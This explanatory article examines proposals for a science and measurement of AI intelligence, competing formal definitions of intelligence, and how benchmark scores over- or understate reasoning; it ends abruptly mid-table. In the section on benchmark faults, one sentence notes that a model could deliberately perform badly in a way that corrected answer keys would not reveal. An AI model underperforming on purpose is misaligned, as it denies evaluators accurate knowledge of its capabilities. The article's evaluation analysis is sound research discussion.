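# The Science and Measurement of General Reasoning in AI, and Whether It Can Predict What a New Model Will Do

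## The proposal for a science and a metrology of intelligence

In debates about AI policy, a "science of intelligence" means a theory for predicting what an AI system will be able to do from the computing power and data used to make it. A "metrology of intelligence" means an agreed way of measuring how much intelligence a system has. Metrology, the science of measurement, covers units, scales, error, and the comparisons that make a kilogram in one laboratory agree with a kilogram in another.

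ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, called for a "robust science and metrology of intelligence" in *A Narrow Path*, a plan it published in 2024. Under the plan, governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks) for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to stop rivalry between countries from undoing the ban. The science and metrology belong to the last phase, as groundwork for powerful AI that humans can control. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the reasoning to Gus Docker in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 25 October 2024.

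The idea predates the campaign. Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, argued that discussion of the dangers of superintelligence cannot go far until people work out what intelligence is and how to measure it. *Avoiding AI Armageddon with metrologically-oriented psychometrics* (2017), a paper at a metrology congress, linked the measurement of minds to the risk of extinction from AI. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, called for a unified science of brains and artificial networks that would draw on physics, neuroscience and AI.

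### Models, compute and scores

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and train it by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat these steps an enormous number of times. The program's behaviour comes from this training rather than from instructions written line by line. Developers call the computing work involved "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

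Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or problem in a benchmark is called an item. A model's performance is its score on a particular test under particular conditions. Its capability is a more lasting property that explains how it performs across many tests.

A model's test performance can overstate or understate its capability. If the training text contained the test questions, the model may score well by recall. If the testers word their instructions badly or allow too little computing time, it may score well below what it could do. Miotti complains in the Future of Life Institute interview that developers may test a model for a week and still be finding new capabilities a year later. This can happen without any change to the model, as people learn to get more out of it.

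### Two demands, and the thermometer

With a metrology of intelligence but no science of it, an inspector could rank finished systems, and perhaps rule that one had crossed a line, but could not predict what the next one would be like. Scaling laws are a partial example of the reverse, laws without a metrology. They are curves fitted to past training runs that use a model's size, data and compute to estimate its error in predicting text, but there is no agreed way to convert that error into a measure of intelligence. Miotti calls scaling laws helpful but objects that they are empirical observations without an underlying theory, and that people who know them well still cannot say at what point a model will write code, or persuade people, as well as a given human.

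On measurement, Miotti starts from intuition. A rock has roughly zero intelligence, a flower slightly more, and a mouse more than a flower, but nobody can say in the same way whether an AI system is at the level of a cat, a dog or a human. People once judged hot and cold by intuition too. Miotti pictures thermometry beginning with somebody putting one hand in a pot of cold water and the other in a pot of hot water, and noting down the difference. Experiments and scales followed, and the scales made clear predictions possible. Miotti concludes that crude comparisons are good enough to begin with, provided that people keep improving them and build theory on the measurements.

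Miotti proposes a crude comparison between AI and remote workers, in which a system is given the same jobs that people do for pay over the internet to see where it fails. Miotti prefers this to the usual multiple-choice benchmarks, which developers optimise against until the scores mean little. A year after the interview, the AI Safety Newsletter described a similar test, the Remote Labor Index, which collects real computer-based projects from fields such as architecture and video game development. In late 2025, AI agents could fully automate very few of these projects, but that result is now old.

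### Why a campaign wants a yardstick

ControlAI's rules are hard to apply without a measure of general intelligence. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's safety conditions, including a cap on how generally intelligent an AI system may become, set so that no system outdoes humans across general tasks. ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* presents the same idea as a licensing scheme for models above certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". The brief sets the compute threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP but gives no number for the intelligence benchmarks.

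Miotti concedes that compute is only a proxy for the missing quantity. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, and a model can also improve its answers by doing more computation when it is used, which a limit on training compute does not capture. The remote-worker test is therefore included as a backstop. A system that outperforms remote workers would count as having crossed the threshold, however little compute went into it.

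Miotti would like to know the level at which intelligence becomes superintelligence, and to stop short of it by a safety factor, as engineers do when they allow a bridge to carry only a fraction of the load that would collapse it. Half the breaking load is a meaningful amount because load has a true zero and equal units. A safety factor for intelligence would need a scale with both. The rock may serve as the zero, but nobody has supplied equal units.

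The lack of a way to measure intelligence weakens the plan itself. The introduction to *A Narrow Path* claims that people can create AI to rival humanity. A reader who checked the source for this claim found a March 2023 magazine article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and arrived at a score of 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article could not support it.

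### The argument in five premises

Miotti does not set the case out formally, but the remarks in the interview fit together as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, and it is a physical phenomenon.
2. A phenomenon of that sort can be put on a scale.
3. With a scale, researchers can find laws that link the inputs (such as compute and data) to the quantity.
4. With such laws, developers can state what a system will be able to do before they build it.
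5. Controlling powerful systems requires such statements.

Few people in the debate dispute that intelligence is physical. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online essay on superintelligence, treats it as a natural phenomenon that science has only begun to understand. There is less agreement on how to define it. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points to a collection of some 70 definitions and doubts that more effort would produce a universal one. Unlike "mass" and "charge" in physics, "intelligence" has no fixed meaning in AI, and researchers keep revising what they mean by it as new systems appear.

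Even if everyone accepted Miotti's definition of intelligence, it would not follow that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Weather is physical too, and forecasters describe it by temperature, pressure, humidity and wind rather than by a single amount. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that things can be comparable without being measurable. For some pairs of systems there may be no answer to which is more intelligent (one plans better, the other learns faster), and there may be no natural unit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and denies that intelligence is a single linear quantity. On that view, a system with outstanding general intelligence may still fail at something obvious, and a high IQ score does not justify conclusions about other kinds of task. Of the five premises, this one has the least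 support in the interview, which illustrates it with a thermometer but gives no reason to believe it.

Even if someone built the scale, there might be no far-reaching laws to find. Nguyen grants that deep learning, the method behind language models, has regularities (more compute tends to improve performance, for example), but thinks most of them hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which both pulls an apple down and keeps the Moon in orbit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They see the obstacle as complexity, not opacity, because researchers can record every number in a network at every step of its training, and they expect a "learning mechanics" to emerge that resembles the branches of physics. They admit that theory currently plays little role in day-to-day practice. The theory they foresee would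 also describe coarse averages over the training process, the network's internal representations and its performance, but not intelligence, so it could succeed without producing ControlAI's scale.

Premise 4 needs a second set of laws, which Miotti leaves out, connecting levels of general intelligence to the particular abilities a regulator wants to know about. Anyone who knows that a pan of water is at 100°C can predict that it will boil, but only because other people have already measured the boiling point of water. Similarly, without the second set of laws, a regulator could not use a forecast of the general intelligence of next year's model to predict whether it can design a pathogen.

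Docker raises an objection relevant to premise 5 in the Future of Life Institute interview. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had the theory, and improved them by tinkering. Simon and colleagues use the same history, and note that the engines helped to motivate thermodynamics. Miotti agrees that developers can build AI without a theory, and are doing so, but answers that they cannot make it safe that way. People can learn from an exploded factory or a crashed plane, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that reaches all of humanity. Nuclear physics at least allowed the makers of the first atomic bombs to calculate whether an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Miotti adds that some later detonations far exceeded what their makers expected. This also counts against the argument for theory, since nuclear physics made the calculation possible but did not guarantee the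 right answer.

ControlAI's case for restricting superintelligence does not depend on a science of intelligence, since its plan puts the ban first and the science last. If researchers never found a scale or laws of intelligence, a supporter of the ban could take that as a reason to extend it. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), David Wood, a futurist who chaired a public discussion of the plan, explicitly ties the restrictions to how the science goes. He would begin with an international pause on superintelligence and widen it to all new AI if the science then went badly. If it went well, a single global body might be allowed to proceed.

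### Prediction without a theory

Miotti argues that controlling AI depends on predicting it, and that prediction depends on a theory of intelligence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by a group of researchers including several in Valencia and Cambridge, agrees that control depends on predictability, as do trust, liability and safety, but does not base prediction on a theory of intelligence. The paper considers it impractical to anticipate every step a system takes, and perhaps undesirable, since people want AI to produce things they could not have produced themselves. Users instead need to foresee whether the result will be good. The paper proposes a separate predictor that uses features of the situation to estimate the chance that the AI system will succeed. This predictor can be a simple statistical model, and it requires no knowledge of how the AI system works inside or how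 intelligent it is.

Some of Miotti's own examples fit this view rather well. A developer can be confident that a network trained only to read cancer scans will not hack other computers, and that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, will output only protein structures. That confidence comes from knowing what inputs the systems can take and what outputs they can produce, not from a theory of intelligence. It does not extend to a general system that writes code and operates other software.

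The disagreement arises because a predictor learns from past successes and failures, either of the system in question or of others like it. That works for the ten-thousandth car trip, because there are records of earlier trips. For the first system more capable than any human, there would be no comparable record, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Miotti thinks only a theory could justify that step.

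### Four moments of prediction

"Predicting what a new model will do" can refer to four different moments, and the forecaster knows different things at each.

- Before training, developers know the planned compute, data and design, and want to know what the model will be able to do.
- After training but before testing, the model exists and they can inspect it, but nobody knows how it will score.
- Before release, the test results are in, and the open question is how the model will behave with real users and tools.
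- Before use on a particular task, one person has one request and wants to know whether this answer will be right.

Miotti asks for prediction at the first moment. Wood describes the same goal as predicting capabilities before systems are "actually switched on", which could mean the first moment or the second. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives examples ranging from a company forecasting the scores of a language model it has not yet trained to a passenger wondering whether a self-driving car will get through rain and fog.

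An imaginary case from the same paper shows how far apart these can be. Six AI systems, A to F, drive cars, and all six have the same average success, 62.5%, which is what five good trips out of eight would give. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and a simple logistic curve describes them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bw))

Here p is the chance of a successful trip, w is the windingness of the road, and a and b are numbers fitted to the car's past trips. With b positive, the chance of success falls as the road gets more winding. Car B follows the same kind of curve, with fog in place of windingness. For cars C and D, a curve with both variables works quite well. For E and F, any pattern is much more complex, if there is one at all.

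Suppose that the manufacturer forecast 62.5% before training, and that road tests confirmed it for all six cars. A passenger about to set off into the mountains can use the map to get a decent estimate for car A, but in car F the best available estimate may still be 62.5%. Car A's average will also drop after release if its buyers live on more winding roads than the test drivers used, even though the car hasn't changed. And a good forecast for car A's single trips doesn't help to forecast how a successor will do before it is trained, because the curve was fitted to car A and the successor's a and b are unknown.

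## What is to be measured: definitions of general intelligence

Miotti's first premise defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. Measuring that ability requires deciding which goals count, how much weight each one gets, and whether it matters how a system came to succeed. Researchers disagree about all three, and their two most exact definitions describe numbers that nobody can compute.

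### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the best-known formal definition. They looked for common ground among earlier definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is Miotti's definition with breadth added. Legg and Hutter then expressed each part of their definition mathematically.

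An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward (a number showing how well the agent is doing), the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one. A more intelligent player also keeps count of the results and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

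Calling the agent π and the environment μ, Legg and Hutter define the agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

- Σ is a sum over a set E, which contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes μ. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
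- 2^−K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight so that the measure reflects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

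Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.5. Agent B earns nothing in the first and 1 in each of the others, so it scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Agent A ranks higher even though B succeeds in more environments.

The length of a description depends on the language. Describing chess takes one word in a language that has a word for it, and a page of rules in one that doesn't. Similarly, K depends on the choice of "reference machine", the computer that the programs are written for. On another machine, the first environment might need 3 bits and the third only 1. Agent A would then score 0.125 and agent B 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

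A theorem shows that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, because each machine can run a program that imitates the other. A fixed number of bits hardly matters when compressing large files. In the example, however, a difference of only two bits reverses the ranking, because environments with short descriptions receive most of the weight.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as people used simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that other machines can distort the scores severely, even for AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score. They described an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then chose a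 machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with any other action scores close to 1. They also showed that there is a machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter suggest that the search for a natural machine should rule them out. But an earlier attempt to identify natural machines failed because the calculation it relied on had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a trusted one with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the trusted one. Improving AIXI does not help either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration can ease the agent's difficulties with a bad choice of weights, but the score would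 still depend on the machine.

The choice of reference machine is arbitrary, and switching machines can change which of two agents is the more intelligent. The kilogram is also an arbitrary convention, but switching from kilograms to pounds multiplies every mass by the same factor, so the heavier of two objects stays the heavier. If governments agreed on a reference machine by treaty, their laboratories would all use the same definition, but their agreement would not be a reason to believe the rankings.

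They could not calculate the scores anyway. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs never finish, and no general method can tell which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test that estimates the infinite sum from a finite sample of environments.

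*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. A regulator might well agree, since an environment with a short description may not matter to anyone.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence contains no term for general reasoning. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, so an agent that earned its rewards without reasoning would get the same score as one that earned the same rewards by reasoning.

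### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a system's results don't always show how it achieved them. In people, skill at chess is good evidence of a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a machine can acquire the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else. Its developers can build the solution in, or supply so much training data that almost every new situation resembles an old one. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

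Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out some details, the formula is an average over tasks of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system does on new situations after practising. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far those situations are from what the system already knew. It is 0 if the simplest program that works perfectly during practice also works well enough on the new situations. Priors are the share of the solution the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it took in while practising.

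Suppose that two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needed 0.3 of experience, so its intelligence score is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second needed 0.7, so its score is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5, half that of the first despite equal skill.

This fits some everyday usage. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that adults are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts. On this view, general reasoning lies in the process that turns a little information into a lot of competence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

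Chollet gives up on a universal scale. His full formula weights tasks by values that he acknowledges are subjective. To compare machines with people, one would choose tasks that matter to people. Chollet thinks this is unavoidable because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb at finding the longest.

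Chollet's formula has the same technical faults as universal intelligence. It defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so they are uncomputable and depend on a reference machine. In practice, Chollet recommends taking systems that start with similar knowledge and comparing how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. He also designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, as a test based on these ideas. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

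Definitions of intelligence also affect whether to test a trained model or the process that produced it. Chollet calls a program that learns to play games an "intelligent system", and the finished player it produces only a "skill program". If the same distinction applies to language models, much of the intelligence belongs to the developer's training process, and the finished model's intelligence is limited to its ability to learn from the material users give it. ControlAI's licensing scheme, however, sets its intelligence benchmarks for models.

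The main reply to Chollet is that users care about skill, however a system acquired it. Legg and Hutter had already taken this position against definitions that include efficiency. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet concedes that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only the task done exactly as specified.

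Which of them is right depends on the purpose of the measurement. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help design a pathogen needs to know its skill, no matter how much data it took to produce that skill. But Miotti wants to predict what systems will do, including on tasks that nobody has tested. For that, it matters a great deal whether a high score came from practice on the same kind of question.

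### Starting from the tests

The psychologist Boring (1923) wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "measurable intelligence is simply what the tests of intelligence test". He meant this as a starting point, to serve until further observation justified a broader definition.

The definition was useful because people's scores on intelligence tests differ widely and are fairly stable. Adults who repeat a test cannot change their scores much, however hard they try, and a second test puts people in roughly the same order as the first. The separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic and verbal relations, correlate less strongly with one another than whole tests do. Boring explained this by supposing that each part draws on both a special ability and a "common factor", which is intelligence. The special abilities more or less cancel out in a total score. General reasoning would belong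 to the common factor, and an examiner could observe it only through arithmetic, vocabulary or some other special ability.

We can't assume that these facts hold for machines. As Legg and Hutter point out, an IQ test relies on the assumption that the person taking it is not a collection of special-purpose programs for number series and shape puzzles. A computer could be exactly that, and it might get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless for anything else. The IQ of 155 reported for ChatGPT in 2023 is open to this objection.

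Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, try to close the gap by requiring novelty. They define artificial intelligence as the "maximal capacity of an artificial system to successfully achieve a novel goal" through algorithms. In a test, the goal is a standardised task that is new to the system and has answers experts agree on. Doing well on material the system has trained on is "artificial achievement", like a law student passing the bar exam. Mastery after very extensive practice is "artificial expertise".

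Their evidence for the distinction comes from studies of people. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students raised their spans to 68 and 82 digits with about 250 hours of practice, and one of them later reached 106. Such gains hardly transfer. In another study, training on digits did not improve people's recall of letters, and training on digits they saw did not improve their recall of digits they heard. An examiner who did not know about the practice would badly overestimate the students' memories.

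Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the AI systems of early 2024 showed achievement and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence. Those systems are long out of date, but the distinction still applies to newer ones. Their concept of intelligence is close to what this reference means by general reasoning, which includes solving unfamiliar problems.

Both halves of the definition are hard to apply. Testers can rarely be sure they have found a system's maximal capacity, which was Miotti's complaint about week-long tests. Novelty is also a matter of degree. An algebra problem with new numbers is new in one sense, but it may be routine for a model that has seen thousands of similar problems. Gignac and Szodorai prefer "novel" to Chollet's generalisation difficulty because they think it is more precise. But their definition leaves the tester to judge how novel a task is, whereas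 Chollet at least tried to specify this.

### The artificial scientist

*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) builds on the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" means the system has limited memory and time, must work in real time, and faces tasks that its designers cannot specify in advance.

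Gignac and Szodorai consider adaptation much too broad a definition of intelligence, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning. Bennett also defines artificial general intelligence by adaptation, but requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" must plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it, none of which skin does. General reasoning is necessary under this definition but not sufficient, since a system that answered every question put to it but could not choose an experiment would not qualify.

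Bennett also objects that Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both score software on its own. A program's success also depends on the hardware or body that turns its output into behaviour, and on its surroundings, including the person who judges the result. Changing either can turn a failure into a success. The objection applies to language models too, since the same model may fail a task with one set of tools and complete it with another.

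Bennett compares two systems by which tasks each can complete. If A completes every task that B does and more, then A is more adaptable. This avoids arbitrary weights but often leaves two systems unranked. In the three-environment example, agent A succeeds only in the first environment and agent B only in the second and third, so neither outranks the other. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) also arrives at a partial order, by a different method. A regulator could use a partial order to say that one system is at least as capable as another in every respect, but not to rank every system on a single scale and set a limit on it.

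### Four hard cases

The definitions give similar verdicts on ordinary people and ordinary computers, but different verdicts on a giant lookup table, a chess engine, a model trained on the test, and a slow but accurate solver. Some of the verdicts below come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the rest follow from what they wrote.

| Definition | Giant lookup table | Chess engine | Model trained on the test | Slow but accurate solver |
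|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across all environments | High | Very low | Almost no gain | High |
| Efficiency in acquiring skill | Near zero | Low | Almost no gain | High, if it learns from little |
| What the tests test | High | No score | Large gain | Low |
| Capacity for novel goals | None, only achievement | Low, mostly expertise | No gain, only achievement | Depends on the time limit |
| Adaptation with limited resources | Low | Low | Almost no gain | Lower than a fast solver |

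The lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in an impossibly large list. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could be highly intelligent by their measure, and say that they do not care how it works. Leike and Hutter similarly proved that a table storing enough of AIXI's opening moves can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For Chollet, such a table has almost no intelligence, because the answers were there from the start. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) denies that a large random table is intelligent, but that case is easier than Block's because a random table is mostly wrong, while Block's is always right. The paper's definition also requires a system to work with finite memory, energy and time, which would rule out Block's table because of its size.

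Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, below a crude program that only records which actions have paid off, because a chess engine does badly at almost everything except chess. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need human help. Gignac and Szodorai's definition has more trouble ruling out a chess engine. Most chess games soon reach a position that the engine has never seen, so winning from there is a novel goal in a narrow sense. Whether the engine counts as intelligent or merely expert therefore depends on a judgement about how much novelty is enough. Bennett's comparison does not rank the engine against an ordinary person, because the engine can beat a world champion and the person can do almost everything else.

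Training on the test barely affects a system's universal intelligence, because the test is only one environment among infinitely many. A real test has to be finite, so it lacks this protection. Legg and Hutter foresaw that an agent might cheat by learning the order of the test environments, and wanted testers to be able to reset its memory. Chollet's formula removes the advantage by counting the training as experience, but the tester then has to know what the model trained on. Under Boring's definition, the inflated score counts as intelligence until a second test gives a different result. This seldom caused trouble with people, because a second test usually gave much the same result.

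The definitions differ most in how they treat someone who solves problems slowly. Boring compares intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so people who work slowly but accurately have less of it and "go up the hill on low gear". Some competent army surgeons got low scores, from which Boring inferred only that they had taken longer to acquire their skill. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the environment stays the same until the agent acts, so time spent thinking doesn't lower its score. Slow learning does, because the agent misses rewards in the meantime. Chollet also penalises slow learning. His formula divides by experience, so a system that needs 100 steps to learn a task scores lower than an otherwise identical one that needs 10. But the formula leaves out computing time, which Chollet mentions only as a possible addition. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes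 a similar addition, dividing the gain in competence by the combined cost of data, energy, development and time.

The same language model can solve problems better when it gets more computing time, but it then takes longer to answer. Under ControlAI's cap on general intelligence, it might be legal with a limit of one minute per question and illegal with a limit of one day. How much the delay matters depends on the danger. Someone designing a pathogen can wait a week for the answer, but an attacker trying to break into a network before its owners fix a flaw may not have that long.

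## When a test score is evidence of reasoning

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure or Chollet's, so people judge how well a model reasons by its test scores. How much a score reveals depends partly on the test's construct validity (how well it measures the ability its makers say it measures) and its reliability (how consistently it gives the same result when repeated).

Suppose a school wants to compare its pupils' reasoning. If it sets 100 logic puzzles in Latin every Monday, the pupils will come out in much the same order each time, but mostly according to how much Latin they know, so the test is reliable but not valid. If the school instead sets one new puzzle in English every Monday, the test is valid because it tests the right ability, but it isn't reliable, since the same pupil may get 100% one week and 0% the next. A year's average on this second test would be good evidence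 of a pupil's reasoning, but a single mark would not.

### How reasoning scores mislead

A model's training data may include the test material, which researchers call contamination. This has probably happened with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that scores drop significantly on new questions of the same kind. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Researchers who spend years trying to raise their scores on one test also end up with methods that suit that test. Testers can guard against these problems by keeping questions secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

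A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof, but was reacting to small movements by the person asking. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, treats the horse as a warning for AI testing and recommends borrowing the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

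Many tests require knowledge or skills unrelated to reasoning. A model may fail a common-sense question because it lacks a fact, or lose marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the required knowledge separately and letting models retry after formatting errors. Zhou and colleagues took another approach, rating how much of each skill every question in 20 benchmarks requires.

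Multiple-choice tests reward guessing. With four options, a model that can solve 40% of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest should score about 55%, and a model that can solve 60% should score about 70%. Guessing raises both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 15. A model scores even higher if it can rule out one or two options without solving the problem.

Other faults make scores too low. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six physics benchmarks. Most of the "wrong" answers they reviewed were the result of ambiguous questions, incorrect reference solutions or grading mistakes. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. Part of the rise may come from dropping bad questions, since the new scores cover only those the experts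 kept. A model could also do badly on purpose, which correcting the answer key would not reveal.

### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Asking a model how it solved a problem is one way to detect shortcuts. Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles that resemble Chollet's ARC but are easier for people. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside".

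In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They sorted the rules into intended rules, unintended rules that also fit the examples, and rules that did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour codes were arbitrary numbers that the testers had used to turn the pictures into text.

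When the models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and about 7% for people.

The comparison with people is less certain than those figures suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for roughly 19% of people's correct grids, because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely but consistent with the data. People also saw pictures while the models received numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts.

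Beger and colleagues test for humanlike abstraction. Finding a numerical pattern that the puzzle's designer overlooked also takes reasoning of a sort, and they do not call such rules incorrect. But whether a solver uses these patterns or humanlike abstraction matters a lot for prediction. A solver that relies on colour codes will fail when somebody renumbers the colours, and you can't tell this from its score on the original puzzles.

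When the models saw pictures instead, accuracy understated their reasoning. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the rule for 23.5% of the puzzles. The models had often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid. All three models are now old, so these figures don't show how well current systems reason, but they do show how much a score can overstate or understate the ability it is meant to measure.

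Checking rules by hand is slow, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, although the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team examined. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on more grids per puzzle. It uses a program to generate the puzzles, which also avoids contamination, and gives models ten new grids for each of 1,600 puzzles. The best openly available model tested got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but no model solved all ten grids on more than 24% of the puzzles.

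If a model had a 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have completed about 1% of the puzzles. If it had understood each rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have completed about 63.5%. The actual result lies between the two, so the models seem to have mastered some rules and partly understood many others, or understood them but made mistakes. A benchmark with one test grid per puzzle could not distinguish these cases. Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar patterns inside the models even when the rules differed. This suggests that the models form real abstractions, though not the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

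### What benchmark makers check

Few benchmarks get this much scrutiny. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords to cut the list to 2,189 and a language model to cut it to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose and assessed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to accompanied 53.4% of them, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

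These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and apply them to GSM8K as an example.

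| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
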